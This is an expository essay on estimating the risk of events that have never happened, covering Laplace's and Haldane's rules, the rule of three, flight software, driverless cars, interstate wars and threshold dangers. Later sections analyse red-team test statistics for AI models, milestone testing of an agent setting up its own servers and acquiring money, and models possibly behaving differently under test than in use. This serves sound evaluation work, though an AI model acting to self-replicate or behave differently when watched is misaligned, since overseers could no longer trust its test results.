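Under all these versions, the event is certain to happen eventually. On Laplace's rule, the probability that the next m trials are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows, however long the record is. In 1847 Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, calculated that if 100 cases have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing too. He admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions" and treated such probabilities of agreement as minimums that other knowledge could raise.

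This happens because a uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuous range of values, so each single value of p gets zero. That includes p = 0, the hypothesis that the event never happens. Updating on evidence multiplies the prior probability, so a probability of zero stays zero. The beta priors have the same defect.

Price thought this was right. He wrote that however constant nature had been, there would always be reason against concluding that it would stay that way. He was right about the sun, which will not last forever, but it is harder to agree with him about arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and by 2014 mathematicians had checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. On Laplace's prior, the next even number is almost certain to pass too, but the conjecture still has a probability of zero. Jeffreys said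 that Laplace's rule did not match his own state of belief "or anybody else's".

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys argued in 1921 that a general law needs its own share of the prior probability. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a formula, which Wagenmakers and colleagues have brought back to attention. Half the prior probability goes to "never", the hypothesis that the event cannot happen, and half to the hypothesis that it has some unknown chance, with Laplace's uniform prior over that chance. A clean record of n trials is certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of 1/(n + 1) under the second. By Bayes' rule, such a record raises the probability of "never" from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2).

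The event can now happen on the next trial only if "never" is false, which has a probability of 1/(n + 2). If it is false, Laplace's rule applies and gives another 1/(n + 2). The risk is the product:

1/(n + 2) × 1/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)²

After 77 years without the event, Haldane's rule puts its probability in the next year at 1 in 6,241. Laplace's rule, which doesn't allow for the possibility that the event can never happen, puts it at 1 in 79. The absolute difference is larger over longer periods. For the next 78 years, the probability is 1 in 2 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 158 under Haldane's.

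The share of the prior that goes to "never" need not be one half. If it is q, the risk on the next trial is

(1 − q) / [(n + 2)(nq + 1)]

Haldane's paper has 1 where the formula above has 1 − q, apparently a misprint. After 77 clean years, the risk is 1 in 764 if q, the prior probability that the event is impossible, is 10%, and 1 in 141 if q is 1%. So even someone who thinks the event is very unlikely to be impossible should estimate a risk well below Laplace's figure.

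Some would also reserve a share of the prior probability for the possibility that the event happens every time. Arbital suggests that even in Laplace's day, "the Sun always rises" and "the Sun never rises" both deserved more weight than the frequencies in between. If the half reserved for general laws is split evenly between "always" and "never", the first clean year rules out "always", and the risk after 77 clean years is 1 in 3,160.

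Haldane's figure is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on a uniform prior for the case in which the danger is real. Under that prior, a real danger would probably have struck early, so 77 clean years are strong evidence against it. If we keep the probability of one half for "never" but use Davidson's first-year probability of 1/50 for a real danger, such a danger has a 39% chance of leaving a clean record for 77 years. The probability of "never" then rises only to 72%, compared with almost 99% in Haldane's version, and the risk next year is 1 in 454.

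| Prior, before the first year | Risk in the next year, after 77 clean years |
|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1 in 79 |
| First-year probability of 1/50 (Davidson) | 1 in 127 |
| Jeffreys's prior | 1 in 156 |
| Half on "never", the rest with a first-year probability of 1/50 | 1 in 454 |
| A tenth on "never", the rest uniform | 1 in 764 |
| Half on "never", the rest uniform (Haldane) | 1 in 6,241 |

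The highest risk is 79 times the lowest, and the record is the same in every row, so we have to choose among the estimates using what we know about the event. Assigning half the prior probability to "never" is hard to defend for nuclear war, since the missiles exist and the people in charge of them have plans for using them. It is much easier to defend for a danger whose mechanism may not work at all.

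### Does an unprecedented catastrophe have a probability?

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a rule for setting the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The rule gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the shortest computer program that would generate its predictions. A program that prints "no event" forever is very short, so "never" gets a non-negligible share of the prior, which avoids the problem with Laplace's rule. But a program's length depends on the programming language, so the weights do too.

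*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on this weakness. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because astronomers keep measuring the orbits that determine it. The essay argues that the chance that AI will destroy humanity is not canonical, because theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety fit the history of AI so far equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore about 1, and everyone keeps the prior their framework suggested.

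The arithmetic is the same as in the reply about the rock, and it is sound. According to the essay, the disagreement does have a limit, because a program in one language can run in another through a translator, and the translator's length caps how far the two priors can diverge. For frameworks as different as those in the AI debate, though, the cap is probably too loose to help, according to the same essay.

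A commenter on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* replied with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see a Moon-sized one heading straight for them. He argued that they could surely work out their chances from physics. Similarly, he said, people who disagree about AI are disagreeing about algorithms, economics and politics. He thought there was plenty of evidence on all three, so an ideal reasoner with enough patience could resolve these disagreements.

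The author agreed about the meteor but not about AI. He answered that everyone accepts how a meteor does its damage, whereas people disagree about which mechanism is at work in AI. Even a large amount of evidence can't help decide between rival theories unless they make different predictions about it.

This answer assumes what it needs to show. If the theories make identical predictions about everything observed so far, the evidence can't separate them, but the essay doesn't survey the evidence to establish that they do. It is also easy to adjust a theory to fit the past. A theory that people have adjusted after each new development did not predict those developments, and by the essay's own method the adjustments lengthen its program and lower its prior.

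The problem is not limited to catastrophes. The villagers with the fence had it too, and Martin and colleagues recount Karl Popper's example from physics, in which Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity fit the evidence available in 1917 equally well. Two years later, astronomers were able to distinguish between the theories by measuring how far starlight bends as it passes the sun, because the two predicted different amounts. More observations of the old kind would not have helped.

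The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of AI without catastrophe would leave the priors unchanged. If advanced AI carried a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the probability of a thousand years without one would be about 1 in 23,000. After such a record, only theories that keep postponing the predicted catastrophe would remain plausible.

The second part of the argument, that people may draw opposite conclusions from the same news, is more persuasive. If a new AI model discovers many unknown security flaws, one person raises her estimate of the risk because she thinks capabilities are outpacing control, while another lowers his because he expects the warning to push governments to act in time. More such news may widen their disagreement. The proposed remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable precursor of the catastrophe and on whether it should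 raise or lower their estimates.

The essay's last argument is that no finite stretch of history can confirm an existential catastrophe, because writers on existential risk often define it as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Any workable test must therefore misclassify some futures, and people with different frameworks will choose different tests. But this is a reason to ask about an event that can be confirmed, such as a nuclear war that kills a billion people before 2050. Similarly, no one can confirm that the sun will rise every day for ever, but Haldane's rule still gives a probability that it will rise tomorrow.

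## How small a risk a clean record can rule out

Laplace's rule and Haldane's rule give very different risk estimates for the same record because they start from different priors. A statistician who doesn't want to choose a prior can instead rule out any probability of the event that would make the clean record surprising.

Assume that conditions are stable: the event has the same chance, p, on every trial, the trials are independent, and someone would notice the event if it happened. The probability of n clean trials is then (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the solution of

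(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It works even for short records. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after 20 clean trials the rule gives an upper bound of 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

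For the 77 years without a war between nuclear powers, the rule gives a bound of 3/77, or about 1 in 26 per year. Laplace's estimate of 1 in 79 and Haldane's of 1 in 6,241 are both well below that, so the bound gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Doctors often say they are "95% confident" that p is below 3/n. This means that if p were any higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, since calculating that probability requires a prior.

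Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on a scan, is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would have the reaction. The report is therefore almost no evidence that the new agent is safer.

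Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, the highest coming from a series of only about 25 patients. Combining the series would give a smaller upper bound, provided that surgeons whose patients had such injuries were just as likely to publish.

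### A bound is not an estimate

Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The programme screened for a disorder that affected about one baby in 250,000, and the test caught 99.9% of cases. Given those figures, the chance that Casey had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and there had been none among the earlier results.

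Casey certainly had the disorder if the false-alarm rate was zero, but the chance was only 1.8% if the rate was at its upper bound of 3 in 13,000. A higher false-alarm rate makes the disorder less likely, so the upper bound, which people use to be cautious, is the more reassuring assumption here. Winkler and colleagues instead based their prior on what experts knew about the test. This gave a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder, almost three times the 1.8% from the upper bound.

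Their approach brings back the problem of choosing a prior. For the contrast agent, they used a prior with a mean equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and after 167 clean patients their estimate fell to 0.022%. It fell that far on so little evidence because their prior puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero. A prior with the same mean but with a = 1 in Davidson's formula gives an estimate of 0.12% from the same data.

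Bounds are also misleading when people add them up, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounding pessimism. Suppose an operation has ten stages, each with its own possible complication, and surgeons have performed it 300 times without any of them. The bound for each stage is 1%, and the ten bounds add up to 10%. But the bound on the total risk is also 1%, because all 300 operations were free of complications.

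### A billion hours without a failure

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have less than a one in a billion chance of failing in any hour of operation. By the rule of three, supporting that claim through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single computer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a prior meant to express complete ignorance about the failure rate. That prior leads to the formula that Sevilla and Erdil later proposed. Under this formula, a program that has run for some time without a failure has a 50% chance of running that long again without one, much as under Laplace's rule. So a program must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have even a 50% chance of doing so for another billion.

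Littlewood and Strigini defend this requirement. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. These figures imply that the fleet operates for about 100 million hours in total. Without a single failure, those hours would be only a thirtieth of the three billion needed.

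Engineers can try to get around this by removing faults, but that gets slower as the program improves. One command and control system averaged 289 units of time between failures after 6,380 units of testing, and it took 74,364 units to reach an average of 1,054. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the hours before a repair to the hours after it.

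A firm's good record doesn't help much either. If the first eight programs made with its methods were all reliable enough, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a 1 in 10 chance of falling short. Running two programs written by separate teams helps less than people might hope, because both teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

Anyone who wants to claim a very low failure rate after a feasible test must therefore have been fairly sure of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after a thousand-hour test, an engineer must essentially have believed that figure before the test began.

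Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought it still held, although cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt about a long simulation is whether the simulator is accurate and would detect a failure, and running it for longer doesn't settle that. They also objected to being cited as having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

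They also suggested that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that its failure rate is below some small number. This resembles how Haldane gave "never" its own share of the prior. That share may be reasonable for a short, simple program.

### Miles without a death

Driverless cars are easier to judge than flight software because there is a known human record to compare them with. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take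 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would need about 96 deaths. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to rule out a higher rate for the cars.

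Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many were on the roads. In that case, the public would be exposed to the risk while the evidence was being collected.

Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven nearly that many miles. Its cars have passed 271 million miles without a human driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies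 about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Those numbers leave little doubt about injuries, as long as the comparison with human drivers is fair. The evidence on deaths is less conclusive. The 275 million mile figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's has at least one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death on the record, the cars would need about 435 million miles to provide the same assurance, and with two, about 580 million.

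The national death rate also covers rural roads and motorways, whereas Waymo has driven mostly in cities. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). This makes it likely that its cars also cause fewer deaths, but that inference depends on a link between serious and fatal crashes, which a count of deaths alone would not need.

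### The long peace

Counting events is less informative when a few of them cause most of the damage. Since 1945 there have been no wars between states on the scale of the two world wars, and relatively few large wars of any kind. Historians call this the long peace, and they disagree about whether war has become less likely or the world has been lucky.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested the second possibility in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He used the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, which records the battle deaths in each. Of the deadliest quarter of these wars, 19 began before 1940, about one every six years. Only five began in the next 64 years, about one every thirteen years.

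Clauset's model assumes that the rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes stay the same over time. Wars begin at random, about one every two years on average. Above about 7,000 deaths, their sizes follow a power law, in which the chance that a war reaches x deaths is proportional to x^−0.53. Wars with at least ten times as many deaths are therefore only 3.4 times as rare.

He simulated many histories from models of this kind and compared them with the real one. Neither the violence of 1914 to 1945 nor the quiet afterwards was unusual. He estimated that the long peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

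A rough calculation from his figures shows why it takes so long. In the model, a war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle, happens about once every two centuries, so the probability of eighty years without one is about two thirds. If such wars had become impossible in 1945, that probability would be 1, so the likelihood ratio is only about 0.67.

People who believe in the long peace can fairly reply that the test would have missed a real improvement. If the risk of a war on that scale had halved in 1945, the probability of eighty years without one would be 82%. Such a record would be 0.82 times as likely if the risk had not changed as if it had halved. Clauset accepts that his result doesn't count against the proposed causes of the peace, such as nuclear deterrence or trade. But it does mean that the record isn't strong support for them, so historians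 have to argue about the causes directly.

The starting date makes the record look better than it is. People chose 1945 because the worst war in history had just ended, and almost any period that starts right after such a war will look peaceful.

### Clean tests of AI models

AI companies red-team their models by trying to make them produce harmful output. One widely used set of test prompts, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind has an upper bound of 0.57%.

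Suppose a company says that a new model is half as likely as the old one to give a harmful answer, and the old one did so 0.1% of the time. To support that claim, the company needs to tell a rate of 0.05% from a rate of 0.1%. The probability of seeing no harmful answers on 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.77. After such a result, someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

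Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful answer. The ratios below compare a given rate with half that rate, for 520 independent prompts. A ratio above 1 favours the higher rate.

| Higher rate | Ratio after no harmful answers | Ratio after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At 0.01%, a clean result is nearly worthless because almost any model would produce one, whereas one harmful answer almost doubles the odds of the higher rate. At 0.2%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. To find where the two are equally strong, let p be the higher rate and n the number of prompts. The ratio is about e^(−np/2) after a clean result and twice that after one harmful answer. The two cancel out when their product is 1:

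2e^(−np) = 1

so p is 0.693/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, a clean result outweighs a single failure, and below it the failure outweighs the clean result. With ten times as many prompts, the crossing point would be ten times lower.

Kaur presents this as good news for testing, and it is for common harms. But when the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.27%, a single harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, just as a clean record is. At a rate of 1%, for example, a model should give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one favors the lower rate, as the table shows. One reproducible example is also enough to show that a model can produce a certain harmful answer, while no number of clean results can show that it never will.

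The prompts are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because test sets often include many versions of the same request. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2%. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that AdvBench and a similar set differed measurably from ordinary users' requests, although the prompts in those sets may be closer to what a real attacker would type.

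A better test can give more evidence of safety than a longer one. Suppose a skilled team would get a harmful answer out of an unsafe model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that at a rate of 0.1%. To use this method, the company would first have to measure the team's success rate on a model known to be unsafe, which companies rarely report. It would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the team tried a hundred prompts. These figures all assume that models behave the same way in tests as they do in use.

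A short test may miss a danger that is certainly real. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) made a software tool fail at random to see how language models would explain the failures. He set the failure rates, from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, no run produced any failures by chance, so he had to arrange some deliberately.

### Tasks with several steps

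Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers and getting money to pay for them, take many steps. Testers almost never see an agent complete the whole task, so they divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time.

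They take a published test with four milestones, in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each. If the chance of success is the same at every milestone, the upper bound on that chance after forty failures is 8.8% at the 97.5% confidence level. That bound is weak, but the agent has to pass all four milestones, and its chance of doing so in four straight attempts is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

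In use, an agent may get many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to finish. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If it keeps its progress after each failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test results show that the risk stays below 1% for just 10 attempts.

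The multiplication works only if the agent's chance at each milestone stays below the measured limit whatever has happened before. Suppose instead that in any given run the agent has an 8.8% chance of having some hidden ability that lets it pass every milestone. Its chance of completing the task is then 8.8%, not 1 in 16,600. The test can't rule this out, because the testers started each attempt afresh from a prepared position. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the idea that the test limits carry over to real use. They also cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates were sometimes too low.

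### When the possible loss is very large

A *tail risk* is a risk of low probability whose harm is so large that it still matters to the decision. Even a small upper bound on that probability may not be small enough. The bound shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of clean trials, but more clean trials don't reduce the harm if the event happens.

Suppose people have used a machine 1,000 times without an accident. The upper bound on the risk per use is 3/1,000. If the worst accident would kill one person, the expected number of deaths per use (the probability of the accident times the number it would kill) is at most 0.003. If it would kill a million people, the expected number could be as high as 3,000. To bring that upper bound down to 0.003, people would have to use the machine a billion times without an accident.

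Kaur's calculations for AI models follow the same pattern. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay should demand a likelihood ratio of 1/100. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean answers to distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. A regulator who thinks the unsafe release would be far more than 100 times as bad needs a smaller ratio, and therefore more clean answers.

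Larger catastrophes may also account for more of the expected deaths, even though they are rarer. In Clauset's model, a war with ten times as many deaths is 3.4 times as rare, so it contributes about three times as much to the expected number of deaths. Most of the expected deaths in the model come from wars so large that the record contains few or none of them.

Casey's case is a reason not to treat the upper bound as the true risk, so the estimate of 3,000 deaths may be far too high. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of an accident on the next use of the machine is 1 in 1,002, which gives about 1,000 expected deaths. Under Haldane's rule, it is about 1 in a million, which gives about one expected death. If the accident could kill only one person, expected deaths would be at most 0.003 whichever rule people used, and they might reasonably decide to use the machine without settling which rule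 was right.

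## Changing conditions and dangers that begin at a threshold

Laplace's rule and the rule of three both assume that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives the standard example of an animal that relied on this assumption. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and eventually wrings its neck. Russell remarked that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

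The chicken's death does not by itself discredit the rule of succession, because the rule gives only probabilities. After 100 days, it gives the chicken a 1 in 102 chance of dying on the next. If the man decided by the same lottery every morning, that could have been a fair estimate even on the day he killed it. *On Induction*, the chapter about the chicken, makes a similar point that someone who has seen many white swans may reason soundly that all swans are probably white, although some are black.

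The chicken was wrong because of the man's reason for feeding it, which Russell doesn't give. Presumably the man meant to eat it. A chick is not worth eating, so the chance that he kills it would be close to zero in the first weeks and grow with the bird's weight. This breaks the rule's first premise, that the event has the same chance on every trial.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader, replaced the chicken with a turkey in *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of *The Black Swan* (2007). The turkey eats well for a thousand days, and the farmer kills it just before Thanksgiving. Suppose the turkey knew that the farmer had picked one of its first 1,001 days, but not which. Every day would start with the same chance, so the first premise would hold. The second premise, independence, would fail, because each safe day leaves fewer days on which the slaughter can fall.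 The turkey should put the risk at 1 in 1,001 on the first day and at 100% on the last. Laplace's rule instead lowers the estimate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,002. The farmer knows the date, so for him the chance is zero for a thousand days and 100% on the last, and the first premise fails too.

Taleb points out that the turkey feels safest when its risk is highest. A turkey that expects breakfast every morning is right 1,000 times out of 1,001, but its one mistake is fatal. Taleb therefore goes too far when he writes that you can learn nothing about what happens next from a thousand days of history. The turkey could have learned of the danger from the fate of earlier turkeys, but not from more days of feeding. If the farmer had killed each of his last forty flocks just before Thanksgiving, Laplace's rule, applied to flocks instead of days, would give a probability of 41/42 that he would do so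 again.

His human examples vary in quality. In the summer of 1982, he writes, large American banks lost nearly everything they had ever earned, because the Latin American countries they had lent to all defaulted at once. Years of repayments were poor evidence about a shock that could hit every loan together. E. J. Smith is a weaker example. He reportedly said in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking of, and his ship, the *Titanic*, sank in 1912. Plenty of other captains could presumably have said the same and retired safely. Smith is famous because of the *Titanic*, so his case doesn't show how often captains with clean records go on to have a disaster.

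Rathmanner and Hutter recount an objection that the rule can rank two risks in the wrong order. It gives a child of 10 an 11/12 chance of living another year and a person of 80 an 81/82 chance, so the child appears almost seven times as likely to die. The mistake is to treat a year at 10 and a year at 80 as exchangeable, even though ageing makes death more likely. Insurers avoid it by comparing one person's eighty-first year with the eighty-first years of many other people. We can't make a similar comparison for a danger to the whole world, because we have only one world to observe.

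### A threshold at an unknown level

A *threshold danger* is one that cannot cause harm until some quantity passes a certain level. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A gram of plutonium could sit on a shelf for a century without exploding, and this would be no evidence about what a larger amount could do. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however long the record is, as with the tiger that could not cross the river before the freeze.

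Usually, though, people don't know where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Suppose water is rising behind a dam with ten marks painted up its face. The engineers think there is a 50% chance that the dam has a weak seam. If it has one, the seam is equally likely to be at any of the ten marks, and the dam will fail when the water reaches it. The water has now passed six marks and the dam has held.

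We can work out the risk using twenty equally likely cards. Ten are numbered for the marks, and ten are blank, meaning there is no weak seam. Each mark the water passes safely rules out one numbered card. After six marks, fourteen cards are left, four of them numbered. The probability of a weak seam has fallen from 50% to 4/14, or about 29%. But the probability that the dam fails at the very next mark has risen from 1/20, or 5%, to 1/14, or about 7.1%.

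| Marks passed safely | Chance that there is a weak seam | Chance of failure at the next mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | – |

Both sides of the dispute about clean records are therefore partly right. As the sceptic says, six quiet levels are evidence against the danger existing, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4. But the next step is still riskier than any so far, as the worried person says.

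Which of the two probabilities matters more depends on what the engineers plan to do. If they plan to fill the reservoir to the top, the risk is 29%, down from 50% when they started. If they plan to raise the water by one more mark, the risk is 7.1%, up from 5%. If they hold the water where it is, there is no risk, because a seam at or below the sixth mark would already have given way.

That last result depends on the dam failing as soon as the water covers a weak seam. Suppose instead that a covered weak seam has a 50% chance of giving way each time the water rises to a new mark. After six safe marks, the probability of a weak seam is 33%, and there is a 6.6% chance that the water has already covered it, so a clean record doesn't guarantee that the threshold is still ahead. Holding the water at the sixth mark for another season carries a risk of about 3.3% if it strains a covered seam as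 much as a rise would.

### The hope function

The problem of a lost letter that may be in a desk, which came up on the AI forums, has the same mathematics as the dam. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave a version of it to 61 American students in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. An assistant puts a letter in the desk 80% of the time, and it is then equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. The long-run hope is the probability that the letter is in the desk, and the short-run hope is the probability that it is in the next drawer. After four empty drawers, the long-run hope has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the short-run hope has risen from 10% to 17%.

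Of the 61 students, 35 correctly said that the long-run hope falls and 27 correctly said that the short-run hope rises, but only 12 got both right. None gave all the correct numbers for either hope, in this problem or in a matching one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running.

The usual mistake was to hold one of the two probabilities fixed. Some students said the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept each remaining drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 percentage points from the 80% for every empty one. Two thirds of all the answers rested on one of these assumptions. The students had all had some introduction to statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they overapplied the lesson that past coin tosses are no guide to the next. The drawers are different because each empty one rules out a place where the letter might have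 been.

Both mistakes are easy to make about a danger. At the dam, someone who keeps the chance of a weak seam at 50% would spread it over the four remaining marks and put the next one at 12.5%, which is too high. Someone who keeps every mark at 5% would put the chance of a weak seam at 20%, which is too low.

A concrete picture helped students somewhat. When the researchers described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group of 54 students got the numbers right. In a later group of 109 at the Hebrew University, 48 solved the long-run question and 73 solved the short-run one. Both groups then tried the bus problem, and nobody solved it. The locked drawers make it easy to see why the chance starts at 80%, but there is no similar picture for why a bus might have stopped running.

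Every place in a sequence can carry the same risk at the start, even if the risk of the next step rises each time nothing goes wrong. People may then mistakenly think that going early is safer. In a novel by Graham Greene, a rich man invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. Five contain large cheques, and the other is supposed to contain a bomb, though that may be a hoax. One guest pushes to the front, saying that the odds will never be as good again. If there is a 50% chance of a bomb, every place in the queue carries a 1 in 12 risk before anyone pulls, because guests further back face the bomb only if nobody ahead of them has set it off. The sixth guest's risk rises to 1 in 7 if the first five survive. Similarly, each mark on the dam starts with a 5% risk, and the seventh reaches 7.1% only if the dam holds at the first six.

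The result also depends on some doubt that the danger exists. In a story that Falk and colleagues cite, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. As he smashes them one by one without finding it, he stays certain, and the chance that the next bust holds the pearl rises, reaching 100% for the last one. Someone equally certain that a danger exists would treat each level passed without a catastrophe only as a sign that the catastrophe is closer. If Holmes had started with a 50% chance that there was a pearl, five empty busts would have lowered it to 1 in 7.

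### Where the threshold might lie

We assumed that the threshold was equally likely to be at each of the ten marks, but other assumptions give quite different answers. Every row below uses a 50% prior probability that the danger exists, and assumes that any danger strikes as soon as the level reaches the threshold.

| Where the threshold would lie | Chance the danger exists after six quiet levels | Chance it strikes at the first level | Chance it strikes at the seventh, after six quiet levels |
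|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any of ten levels | 29% | 5% | 7.1% |
| More likely higher up, with weights rising from 1 to 10 | 38% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| More likely lower down, with weights falling from 10 to 1 | 15% | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| Half as likely at each level as at the one below | 1.4% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Only at one of the top four levels | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Equally likely at any of a hundred levels | 48% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

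Surviving a level never raises the chance that the danger exists, but the risk at the next level can rise, fall or hardly change. It falls when the threshold was most likely to be at a low level, because surviving the low levels then removes most of the reason to worry. Laplace's rule is an extreme case. Before the first trial, it puts the probability that the event first happens on trial 1 at 1/2, on trial 2 at 1/6, on trial 3 at 1/12 and so on. Because so much of the probability is on early trials, surviving them greatly lowers the estimated risk on the next one.

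If the threshold can lie only at one of the top four levels, the six quiet levels are no evidence of safety, as with the gram of plutonium. For people who expect a danger to begin only at a high level, as many who worry about self-improving AI do, quiet at lower levels is almost no evidence of safety.

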